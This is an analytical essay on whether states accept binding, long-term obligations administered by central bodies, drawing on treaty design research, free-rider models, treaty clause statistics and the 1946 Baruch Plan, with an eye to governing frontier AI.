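# Do states accept binding, long-term obligations run by a central body? Evidence from nuclear, environmental and health treaties, and its bearing on frontier AI

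## What the question means and why states hesitate

A treaty is a written agreement by which states take on duties towards one another under international law. Some treaties create a permanent body and give it authority over their members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, sends inspectors to check what states do with nuclear material. Governments have used treaties to limit nuclear weapons, protect the ozone layer, cut greenhouse gas emissions and contain disease. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the computing power behind them. Many proposals for governing it would similarly give states duties that last for decades and set up an international body to inspect, write rules or enforce them. The older treaties offer the nearest evidence of how states might respond.

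International obligations exist, as Hurd notes in *International Organizations*, because states have consented to them, and they mostly bind only the states that did. The question is therefore what governments will consent to, and whether they will keep consenting once the obligation becomes burdensome.

### Binding force, duration and central authority

The question combines three things that often do not occur together: how firmly a duty binds, how long it lasts, and how much authority a central body holds. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides widely used terms for binding force and central authority. It describes international rules along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds a state, so a breach makes the state responsible and lets injured states seek redress. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct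 it requires or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

Each dimension can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise and expressly not binding. Vague wording can enlarge a central body's power, because the body then decides what the words mean. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to avoid delegating broad authority.

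This scheme does not treat time as a separate dimension. Abbott and colleagues treat a right to withdraw as something that softens an obligation, whereas Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, count permanence among the things that make an international body independent of its members. A long-term obligation is a legally binding duty that states intend to last for decades or without end, beyond the governments that accepted it. How long it lasts in practice depends on how easily a state can renegotiate or leave, which is only partly determined by the legal text. Bradley and Kelley argue that leaving the euro would be hard whatever the treaties allow, because the currency is embedded in the European Union's monetary policy. It was much easier for the United States to withdraw in 2005 from a stand-alone protocol that gave an international court authority over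 consular disputes.

In Bradley and Kelley's definition, delegation takes place when at least two states empower an international body to make decisions or take action. The body's decisions need not be binding. An obligation is centralised when the international body, rather than each state for itself, decides what it requires, checks whether states comply or enforces it.

### From advice to punishment

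Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight types of authority that states hand over: legislative, adjudicative, regulatory, monitoring and enforcement, agenda-setting, research and advice, policy implementation, and the power to delegate further. They do not rank these types, but Abbott and colleagues rank central powers from a forum for negotiation up to binding regulations with central enforcement. The table combines the two schemes but separates monitoring from punishment, which Bradley and Kelley group together, because a state may well accept inspectors and refuse sanctions.

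| Central power, from weaker to stronger | What the body can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forum and advice | Host talks, assess research, recommend | UN General Assembly; Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Monitoring | Collect reports, publish findings, send inspectors | Human rights committees; IAEA |
| Rule-making | Adopt binding interpretations or amendments, sometimes over objections | World Trade Organization, by three-fourths of members; International Monetary Fund, with 85 per cent of voting power for some amendments |
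| Punishment | Impose sanctions, authorise force, imprison individuals | UN Security Council; International Criminal Court |

Parties to an agreement usually rely on monitoring for verification, which means establishing whether the others are keeping the agreement. The IAEA's monitoring, called safeguards, uses accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. An opt-out rule is a milder form of rule-making, in which a new rule binds every state that does not object in time.

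The order reflects legal power, but a government's concerns may follow a different order. Bradley and Kelley point out that monitoring can reduce a state's autonomy when it involves physical intrusion on the state's territory. A defence ministry might object more to an inspector in a weapons laboratory than to a technical rule that it can decline.

### What a state gives up

Bradley and Kelley list four drawbacks for states that delegate authority to a central body: they lose autonomy, they have to compromise on policy, they face greater consequences for breaking a promise once the body is watching, and the body uses money and staff. These drawbacks are greatest in security, because it concerns the survival of the state, and smaller in areas such as international waters or outer space, which no state governed before.

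How much states give up also differs greatly between members of the same treaty. Bradley and Kelley compare the Dominican Republic with Iran. Both may in theory accept the same limits on nuclear weapons from the IAEA, but the Dominican Republic gives up nothing that it wanted or could have built. This matters when judging the evidence, because a long list of parties can consist mainly of states that gave up little.

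States also don't know all of their duties when they join. Members of the United Nations promise to carry out decisions that the Security Council has not yet made, and Hurd describes the risk that such open-ended powers create unexpected obligations. The General Assembly can only make recommendations, and Hurd suggests that many members would probably not have joined if it could compel them.

Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, argues that critics exaggerate the conflict between delegation and sovereignty. In her view, a state that chooses to delegate is exercising its sovereignty, and it often achieves a goal it could not achieve alone. Her argument answers the complaint that delegation is illegitimate, but it does less to explain why governments hold back, as they do in one of her own examples. The Genocide Convention sends disputes to the International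 Court of Justice, and many of the states that ratified it entered reservations against that clause, accepting the treaty's duties but not the court's jurisdiction.

### Free-riding in numbers

Governments also hesitate because each may do better by leaving the effort to others. This problem arises with global public goods, such as an intact ozone layer, which benefit all countries whether or not they helped provide them.

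Suppose that 100 identical countries each decide whether to contribute to such a good. Each contribution costs the contributing country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country that contributes alone pays 10, receives 3 and loses 7, so no country contributes alone. If all 100 contribute, each pays 10, receives 300 and is 290 better off.

Now let some of them sign a treaty under which members contribute and outsiders do not.

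| Members | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Does the group hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | No: members do better without a treaty |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | No: a member that leaves gets 12 |
| 100 | 290 | none outside | No: a member that leaves gets 297 |

Only a group of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so the treaty collapses and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0. No outsider wants to join, because it already gets 12 without contributing and would get only 5 as a fifth member. In any larger group, a member that leaves saves 10 and forgoes 3, for a net gain of 7, while the others continue. Four contributions yield 4 per cent of what full cooperation would bring.

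The reasoning comes from the economist Scott Barrett. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) sets out two models of treaties that each party prefers to keep even though no outside power can compel it. In both models, treaties do little to improve on non-cooperation when many countries share the resource. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) gives the simple version behind the example, in which the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number at or above the cost divided by the benefit. With a cost of ten and a benefit of three, the ratio is 3.33, so the stable group has four members.

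Under this formula, raising the benefit of each contribution from 3 to 4 makes full cooperation worth 390 to each country but shrinks the stable group to three. Barrett (1999) similarly concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest where the gains from it are largest, because stiffer penalties are needed to offset the temptation to leave.

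A penalty above 7 on every outsider would remove the gain from leaving, so all 100 countries would stay. The ozone treaty's threat of trade bans on outsiders worked on this principle. Such threats are hard to make believable because punishment usually hurts the countries that carry it out, and a heavier penalty hurts them more. Barrett argues that payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain, although they can make joining attractive to poor countries and make penalties on those countries fair.

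The example makes the strong assumptions that all countries are alike, that each contributes fully or not at all, and that costs and benefits stay constant however many take part. It also assumes that countries decide only once, form at most one group, and keep their word. Real states differ in size and wealth, deal with each other repeatedly, and care about their reputation. When only two countries are involved, repeated dealings can sustain full cooperation because each can threaten to break the agreement if the other does. Barrett finds that this result may fail with three or more countries if they can renegotiate, as real states do.

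McEvoy and Stranlund drop the assumption that members comply. In their model, members pay for an independent body that audits them and fines violators. Under these assumptions, the cost of a central body prevents some agreements from forming, but those that do form have more members, because it takes more members to make the agreement worthwhile. If inspection cost each member 3 in the example above, the stable group would grow from four members to five.

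The incentives are different when states know the threshold beyond which catastrophe follows, a case that *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* discusses. A large emitter that trusts enough others to act then has its own reason to act, because its effort prevents the disaster. If the threshold is uncertain, the incentive to free-ride returns, and people in experiments are then unlikely to cooperate. Agreeing that a danger exists may therefore do little to change governments' incentives if they don't know where the threshold lies.

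Barrett observes that states mostly keep the treaties they join, but high compliance does not show that any of these problems has gone away. Scholars disagree about why states comply. Some credit reputation and the custom of keeping promises, while others suspect that states sign only what they would have done anyway. Barrett thinks both groups neglect the states that stayed out. A treaty can also draw in every country by requiring very little of each.

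### Kinds of public good

How many countries must act depends on the public good in question. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts global public goods by the kind of effort they need, and a review of the book (Anomaly, 2009) summarises three of the kinds. Some goods need only a single best effort. For example, one country with the means could build a system to deflect an asteroid and protect everyone, though its leaders would still prefer that someone else paid. A weakest-link good needs every country. The standard example is polio eradication, since the virus survives if one state fails to eliminate it. An aggregate-effort good depends on the combined contributions of many countries, and small countries can stay out without much harm.

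The ozone layer, the climate and a carbon price on shipping are goods of this additive kind, and free-riding is the main danger for them. Health agreements are mixed. Eradication and the early reporting of outbreaks depend on the weakest link, while a single laboratory may develop a vaccine for all. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies stability reasoning like Barrett's to vaccination, so free-riding is a problem for infectious disease too.

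Barrett treats mutual restraint, where the good consists of what states agree not to do, as a separate category. Nuclear arms control fits it. Restraint may cost little money, but a state that holds back while its rival secretly cheats can lose its security, so verification is more urgent than in most environmental treaties. The number of states involved also matters. Two nuclear rivals can respond directly to each other's breaches. A ban on the spread of weapons to any further country is also partly a weakest-link problem, because one new nuclear state can lead its neighbours to reconsider their own restraint.

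### Costs now, benefits later

The 100-country example does not account for time. Suppose the benefit of 300 arrives thirty years after each country pays its 10. A government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values that benefit at about 69 today, so the net gain from full cooperation falls from 290 to 59.

Delay also weakens the promise. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it suits a government today but will not suit it, or its successor, when the time comes to act. A cabinet that signs a treaty cannot choose who governs in twenty years or what they will want, and no authority above the state can hold a later government to the bargain. Domestic politics adds to the difficulty because the industries and taxpayers who bear the cost can press their case at the next election, while many of those who would benefit are too young to vote or not yet born.

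Bradley and Kelley see delegation as a way to make states' promises more credible, because a body that monitors the parties, and perhaps enforces the rules, reduces their incentive to renege. But delegation also makes states hesitate, because they cannot fully foresee what the body will require of them. Longer obligations increase both the need for such a body and this uncertainty.

*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, drawing on work by Hovi and colleagues, distinguishes three incentives that countries need: to join with a deep commitment, to remain, and to comply while they are members. A treaty can provide one and fail to provide another. For example, states readily join a treaty that asks little of them, and a severe penalty for breach does little to hold a state that is free to withdraw.

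One common response is the framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves the costly duties to later protocols. Governments took this approach in the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, and two years later some of them agreed on precise limits.

### How states join and leave

A state's signature normally expresses support for a treaty's text. The state takes on the treaty's duties by ratifying it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions it sets, often a minimum number of ratifications. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general code on the subject, then requires the parties to perform it in good faith. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* relies on this rule to justify assuming that countries can commit themselves at all.

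The same convention allows a state to leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A fundamental change of circumstances can also release a state, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the duties that remain.

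States seldom need to argue about such grounds, because many treaties have an exit clause that sets out when a party may withdraw and how much notice it must give. The Outer Space Treaty requires only notice. Arms control treaties usually contain an extraordinary-events clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues trace the wording to the 1963 test ban and point out that each state judges for itself whether the condition is met. The drafters still meant the clause to put some limit on a right to withdraw that might otherwise have seemed unconditional.

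A state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to comply once the notice period ends. Barrett therefore argues that deterring breach and deterring withdrawal should be considered together, because penalties for members hardly matter if nothing discourages a state from leaving. Even a treaty of unlimited duration may bind a government determined to leave for no longer than its notice period.

### Conditions to test against the cases

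The theory suggests six conditions under which states might accept long-term, centralised obligations and stay bound by them. These conditions are hypotheses, and some are in tension with others.

- Low cost. A state that gives up little has little reason to refuse or to leave. In the example, a cost below 3 would lead every country to contribute without any treaty, so easy cases say little about whether the obligation itself changed behaviour.
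- Verification. States should accept restraint more readily when they can detect cheating, provided that the inspections do not themselves expose too much.
- Penalties on outsiders. These should widen participation where the gain from staying out is large, but only if the members would really impose them.
- Payments. Money or technology should draw in states for which the cost exceeds the benefit. Someone must then keep the paying states to their word.
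- Consent of the leading states. The countries with the greatest capabilities usually have the most to give up, and for many goods little happens without them. They may demand a veto or an exemption in return.
- Room to revise or leave. An exit clause or an opt-out rule makes the first signature less frightening and lets the parties adjust to new facts, at the price of a weaker promise.

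## What large sets of treaties show about duration, exit and delegated authority

The best-known treaties, such as those on nuclear weapons and climate, are a small and unusual part of international law. States have registered tens of thousands of agreements with the United Nations, many on matters like double taxation or food aid. A random sample of these agreements shows how often an ordinary treaty has a fixed term, an exit clause or a role for a central body. These base rates help identify which features of the nuclear, environmental and health regimes are exceptional.

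The political scientist Barbara Koremenos compiled the main sample of this kind. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she uses it to argue that states fit a treaty's procedural clauses to the problem they face. For example, she expects treaties to provide for central punishment where members are tempted to cheat, but not where they only have to agree on a technical standard that everyone will then want to follow.

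### A random sample of agreements

The sample contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, more than two-thirds of them concluded between 1970 and 1999. Koremenos (2009) describes the method in a working paper with the same title as the book. She listed the agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series under headings for economics, the environment, human rights and security, put each list in random order and worked through it. She left out those between a single state and an international organisation, those too vague for anyone to judge performance, and those that merely carry out another treaty. At least two trained coders read each text and answered more than 500 questions about it. On average they disagreed on about 4 per cent of the answers. A separate group judged what problem each agreement addressed.

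A 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Øresund, the strait between them, shows what this second group looked for. Each country could save money by treating less waste water, neither could easily see what the other discharged, and nobody knew how much pollution the strait could absorb. The agreement required special rules for the most vulnerable waters but left a joint commission to define which waters those were. Two friendly neighbours thus let a central body decide part of their obligations to each other.

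The table shows how common the main clauses are. Its figures come from the book's opening chapter and the chapters *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, *Dispute resolution provisions*, *Punishment provisions* and *Monitoring provisions*.

| Clause | All agreements | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | More than half | Economics over 80 per cent; environment just over half |
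| Withdrawal clause | 70 per cent | – |
| Escape clause | 19 per cent | – |
| Any dispute settlement | About half | Environment under a third; human rights about twice that share |
| Any monitoring | 60 per cent | Disarmament 89 per cent; monetary agreements none |
| Monitoring that involves an international organisation | – | Human rights 63 per cent; disarmament 63 per cent; other security agreements under a quarter; economics 10 per cent |
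| Formal punishment | – | Economics and human rights almost half; security about one-sixth |

The shares count every agreement equally, so a food-aid deal between two countries weighs as much as a major arms control treaty. In an early version of the sample, 71 of the 145 agreements were economic. More importantly, the coders found an enforcement problem, where a party gains by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs, in only 27 per cent of that early sample. Climate and arms control treaties belong to this minority. The shares therefore mostly describe what states accept when promises are fairly easy to keep. Harder cases could differ in either direction, because they give states more reason both to want a central enforcer and to fear one.

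### Why most agreements have an end date

Even ordinary treaties rarely bind states with no written limit or way out. Only 13 of the 234 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no fixed term, no withdrawal clause and no escape clause. An escape clause lets a party suspend a duty in special circumstances without leaving the treaty. A treaty with no stated duration normally continues indefinitely, so states that want permanence need not write anything, but most states write in an end date.

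This is puzzling if states make promises credible by making it hard for themselves to back out. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, explains it by uncertainty. Events outside the parties' control can change who gains from an agreement, so a government that would refuse a permanent bargain may accept the same bargain for a few years. Her coders found a high degree of this uncertainty in 60 per cent of the agreements, and statistical tests on the sample support the link between uncertainty and fixed terms.

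Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee and relied on importing countries to enforce them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, which expected to grow, wanted shares that could change. A fixed term with renegotiation at the end made a deal possible. The parties revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States joined because it feared that collapsing coffee prices would destabilise Latin America during the Cold War. Koremenos thinks it would probably have refused an agreement without an end date.

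Cooperation on coffee lasted about twenty-five years, much longer than any single agreement. It ended when prices had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. Letting cooperation end does little harm when the problem has gone away. Relying on renewals is riskier when the danger persists, because each renewal gives every important party another chance to leave or demand better terms.

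A treaty can last a long time and still require little of its parties. Koremenos suggests that the short coffee agreements required a larger change of conduct than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. The United States may be willing to ratify a permanent treaty because its wording is vague. She is responding to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who found that American treaties stay on the official list of treaties in force for longer than executive agreements, which bypass the Senate's treaty procedure. Nyarko took this as a sign that treaties express a stronger commitment. But an agreement that expires on schedule has not failed, and the parties often replace it with another, so the number of years a treaty survives is a weak measure of what it achieved.

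Some governments nevertheless want to bind their successors. Kiesow Cortez, in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, likens signing a treaty to making a central bank independent. A government may give up control of interest rates because investors would not otherwise believe its promise of low inflation. It may likewise sign a treaty to reassure investors or make its reforms harder to undo. How much it gains depends on domestic institutions, such as the number of actors who can already block a change of policy. Kiesow Cortez offers these as hypotheses and does not test them. If they are right, a government may favour a long obligation because it expects to lose power and the treaty would bind its successor.

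### Notice periods and the cost of leaving

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, calls withdrawal clauses "pervasive". Such clauses can help a treaty form, even though they can also weaken it. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons. Joining is less risky for a state that can leave if other members do or if circumstances change. The clause also protects the members that stay, because others must give notice before leaving. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, are among the scholars who link long notice periods in particular to less free-riding.

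How much a notice period protects the other members depends on what they can do with the time. If a state learns that its rival will leave an arms control treaty in six months, it can start preparing its response. In the earlier example of 100 countries, notice would help much less, because it would only delay the gain from leaving.

Exit terms vary widely. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, as Huikuri (2023) explains, no state could withdraw during the first three years, and notice then took at least twelve months. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, is stricter, and continues to apply to existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves. A period that long can outlast the government that decides to leave, so it comes closer to a long-term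 obligation than an ordinary notice period does. Such terms suit treaties that protect identifiable assets, such as a power station built while the treaty applied. A promise to cut emissions or refrain from building a weapon has no obvious equivalent.

A change of government can threaten a long-term commitment but does not always end it. Leeds and colleagues (2009), whose work Kiesow Cortez summarises, found that a change of leader makes non-democracies, but not democracies, more likely to end a military alliance early. They argue that democracies replace their leaders often but in an orderly way, without radical shifts in policy. Allies want each other's help, so the finding may not extend to treaties that require restraint between rivals or sacrifices for a global good.

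Central bodies can also disappear. Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan (1996), whose count Koremenos cites, found that only two-thirds of the intergovernmental organisations that existed in 1981 were still active in 1992. A permanent staff and headquarters do not guarantee that states will keep using an organisation.

### What states hand over

Delegation is common but usually modest. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, finds that almost half of the agreements in her early sample delegate something. They most often delegate dispute settlement, often to an existing arbitration tribunal or court. The average agreement does not create an intergovernmental body. States that accept some central authority therefore tend to give a new task to an institution they know, which commits them to less than founding one with open-ended powers.

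States delegate authority more often, especially to outside bodies, when the problem is complex, for instance because parties are tempted to cheat or face much uncertainty. They also delegate more when the parties are more numerous or more different from each other, and less when the parties are on average more democratic. Having a superpower among the parties makes no difference to whether they delegate. This counts against the simple view that great powers never accept central authority, but the result does not distinguish between delegating a fisheries dispute and delegating control over weapons, which are very different acts.

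Powerful states can also accept a central body on unequal terms. Koremenos notes that they may secure weighted votes or monitoring that applies only to others. More than a quarter of the economic and security agreements in the early sample gave members unequal procedural rights, but none of the human rights agreements did. A treaty can have a strong central body and still leave its most powerful members largely in control, so when a leading state joins, it matters whether the body's authority extends to that state.

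Security agreements often provide for monitoring but seldom for formal punishment. Nearly nine in ten disarmament agreements provide for monitoring, but only about one in six security agreements names a punishment. Koremenos quotes Charles Lipson's (1984) argument that a state that cheats in security matters may gain an immediate and overwhelming advantage, which it cannot do in most economic matters. Given that danger, one would expect states to want strong penalties in security agreements.

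Koremenos (2014) suggests that states sometimes leave penalties out of treaties on purpose. The International Coffee Agreements described punishments in great detail, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains none. She theorises that states may still punish breaches informally. Monitoring makes this possible, since a state that learns of a breach can respond in kind even if the treaty provides no sanction. The pattern supports the earlier distinction between accepting inspectors and accepting sanctions. It also means that a security treaty may be enforced more strongly than its text suggests. However, this enforcement depends on the will and strength of individual states, so it is not centralised in the sense used here.

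### Cooperation without a treaty

Koremenos's data cover only formal agreements, so they miss cases where governments cooperated but chose not to bind themselves. Roger's *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016) counts the bodies that result from such choices. To qualify as informal, a body must be founded by states, have a limited organisational structure and rest on a non-binding agreement. The Group of Twenty is the best-known example. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering describes itself as a multilateral organisation but states in its terms of reference that its authority does not come from a treaty.

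| Year | Informal bodies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 5 per cent of the total | About 100 bodies of both kinds |
| 1960 | 14 | About 185 formal bodies |
| 1975 | 31 | Growth in formal bodies begins to slow around this time |
| 2005 | 179 | Nearly 600 bodies of both kinds |

By 2005, when the data end, informal bodies made up roughly a third of all active intergovernmental organisations. States kept founding organisations at about the same rate after the mid-1970s, but a growing share of the new ones had no basis in binding law.

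One explanation for why states choose informal bodies is that they suit some problems better, because they can act fast, adapt and keep discussions confidential. On this account, states should still prefer formal organisations when many countries take part or the temptation to cheat is strong. Roger objects that bodies doing the same work in different regions, such as fighting money laundering, often differ in how formal they are. He argues that officials in powerful states also choose informality to keep their freedom of action, and that politicians use it to get around opponents at home. His statistical analysis finds that the nature of the problem matters somewhat, but these domestic motives have a powerful effect. An informal body may therefore reflect what a powerful government could get past its legislature more than what the problem required.

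### Do treaties change behaviour?

None of these counts shows that a treaty changed what a state did. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states enter only agreements that already match their interests, which would make compliance a result of selection. *Dispute resolution provisions* treats this argument as a variant of the realist view that international institutions have little influence on what states do. If they are right, even treaties that change nothing would have near-perfect compliance, and that record would not show how the same states would behave under a more demanding duty.

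Chayes and Chayes (1993) take a more hopeful position, often called the managerial view. In a passage that Koremenos quotes, they argue that compliance problems are likely to be manageable without strong enforcement if an agreement is sensible, comprehensible and realistic about how states will behave. They see a breach as a sign of a fault in the rules or their application, to be remedied by clarifying or adjusting them. Koremenos replies that this does not explain why so many economic agreements contain formal punishments. She argues that a punishment clause can itself be part of good design, depending on the problem.

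She also answers the selection argument by pointing out that states would have little reason to negotiate treaty details so carefully if treaties had no effect, yet the clauses vary systematically with the problem the treaty addresses. This is good evidence that governments expect the clauses to matter, but weaker evidence that treaties change conduct, since a government might take equal care over a promise it intended to keep anyway.

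Selection also continues after a state has joined. Reservations, such as those to the Genocide Convention's court clause, accompanied 32 per cent of human rights agreements when they entered into force, but only 1 per cent of economic ones. A state that has excluded a clause it dislikes can comply fully with the rest, and one that withdraws lawfully is no longer counted as a member and is never counted as a violator. Because of both practices, compliance rates overstate how willing states are to accept a treaty's duties.

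Research on democracies illustrates how much states' commitments can differ from their conduct. Kiesow Cortez reports that Neumayer (2002) found that democracies make stronger international environmental commitments than other states. Researchers who measure environmental outcomes have found it much harder to show that democracies also comply better.

The two positions call for different evidence from the cases. Answering the selection argument requires knowing what a state was doing before the treaty, what it would probably have done without it, and whether the states with the most to lose joined. The most useful evidence comes from times when a duty became more burdensome than members expected. If a state then keeps a promise it clearly regrets, the treaty has probably had some effect of its own, although fear of retaliation or loss of payments may explain its behaviour as well as respect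 for the rules. If members leave or stop complying as soon as the burden grows, the treaty had probably demanded little of them before. Assessing the managerial view requires looking at what happened after a breach, especially whether clearer rules, better information or practical help brought the state back into compliance without a penalty.

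## What nuclear powers accepted for themselves: from the Baruch Plan to New START

Governments can easily accept limits on a technology they do not have. The selection argument is harder to sustain when a state limits a technology in which it leads, so the limits that nuclear powers accepted on their own programmes matter. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed putting the most dangerous atomic work everywhere, including its own, under an international authority.

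### The American plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants what the United States should suggest to it. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, first considered a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors.

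The consultants unanimously rejected this idea. Much of the work is the same for atomic power and atomic bombs, so inspectors would have to detect a change of purpose inside plants that nations could lawfully run. A single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job, and they pointed out that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on an unknown principle.

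Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority that would itself own and run the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to weapons research. Nations could still use research reactors and, under licence, produce power with "denatured" fuel that the consultants believed unsuitable for bombs. Inspection would be simpler, because any dangerous plant outside the authority would be a breach whatever its owner intended. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a state seized the plants on its territory, it would reveal its intentions, and the others would have plants of their own with which to respond. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the consultants were wrong about the fuel, which cannot be denatured in this way.

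The report gave much less detail on the transition to international control. The authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, and finally explosives. The United States would lose a monopoly that the consultants did not expect to last. But its plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, leaving it well placed if the scheme collapsed. Barnard and colleagues set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They left the timing of the steps to negotiators, though they wrote that it might determine whether other states accepted the plan.

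Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, presented a revised version on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed that the authority manage or own all activities potentially dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. It left private industry a larger part in mining and refining than the consultants had wanted. Baruch's main addition was punishment. He listed five offences, including possessing a bomb and interfering with the authority's work, and asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible.

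Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers can veto such penalties in the Security Council. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months. Time's report that month, *Faces to the Sun*, describes warm applause for the speech and private complaints among delegates that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

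Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its remaining know-how only once the control system was working and punishments for violations were in place.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. A committee would then work out methods of control and sanctions. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, a cable sent on the evening of the proposal, counts the three months from signature (Australian Delegation to the United Nations, 1946), whereas Zaidi and Dafoe count them from the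 treaty's entry into force.

The Dutch delegate objected in July that bans of this kind had a poor record. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report of his speech in Papers Past, thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteriological warfare, but all the major states had continued their research and held large stocks.

During the autumn the two sides' stated positions moved closer. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed that no country could veto the inspectors' daily work. *1946: Creating the Postwar World* (Kihss, 1946), a dispatch for the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported that by December the veto over punishments was the only major point of disagreement. On 30 December the commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where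 the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan never took effect.

### Why it failed

One explanation is the order of the steps. An early survey of uranium would have exposed Soviet resources while the United States still kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that Washington wanted to see the Soviet Union's only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, before deciding whether to continue the game. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check the other countries. A more balanced sequence was conceivable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a State Department plan of December 1945 under which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

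The difficulty over inspection would have remained even with better timing. The United States wanted enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme. Soviet leaders feared that foreigners with that much access could locate targets for a preventive attack and perhaps weaken the regime. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

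The third explanation is that neither government seriously wanted agreement. Cables between Molotov and Stalin, cited in the historian David Holloway's Wilson Center essay *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. But he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway doubts that the Soviet leaders thought agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Many American officials relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their lead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

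The third explanation has the strongest evidence, because both governments kept working on bombs while they talked. The other two are still relevant. A government that expects to be exposed halfway through a process has good reason not to want it. The dispute over the veto probably mattered least because, as Zaidi and Dafoe observe, the only real sanction against a great power would have been war, which no voting rule could have compelled or prevented.

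### Limits that rivals checked themselves

The superpowers later accepted limits on their own arsenals, but without an authority above them. By 1972 the Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States, and each side could now count the other's missile silos by satellite, without sending inspectors across the border. Zaidi and Dafoe list rough parity among the few circumstances that might have made a bargain possible in 1946. The table compares the main agreements with two global treaties that rely on a central body.

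| Agreement | Duration | Who checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited; six months' notice after extraordinary events | The two parties, mainly by satellite | United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | Fifteen years, renewable | The two parties, with inspections on site | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | The two parties, with inspections on site | Expired in 2026 |
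| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited; 90 days' notice after extraordinary events | Central inspectorate | In force since 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Unlimited; six months' notice after extraordinary events | Central monitoring network | Not in force |

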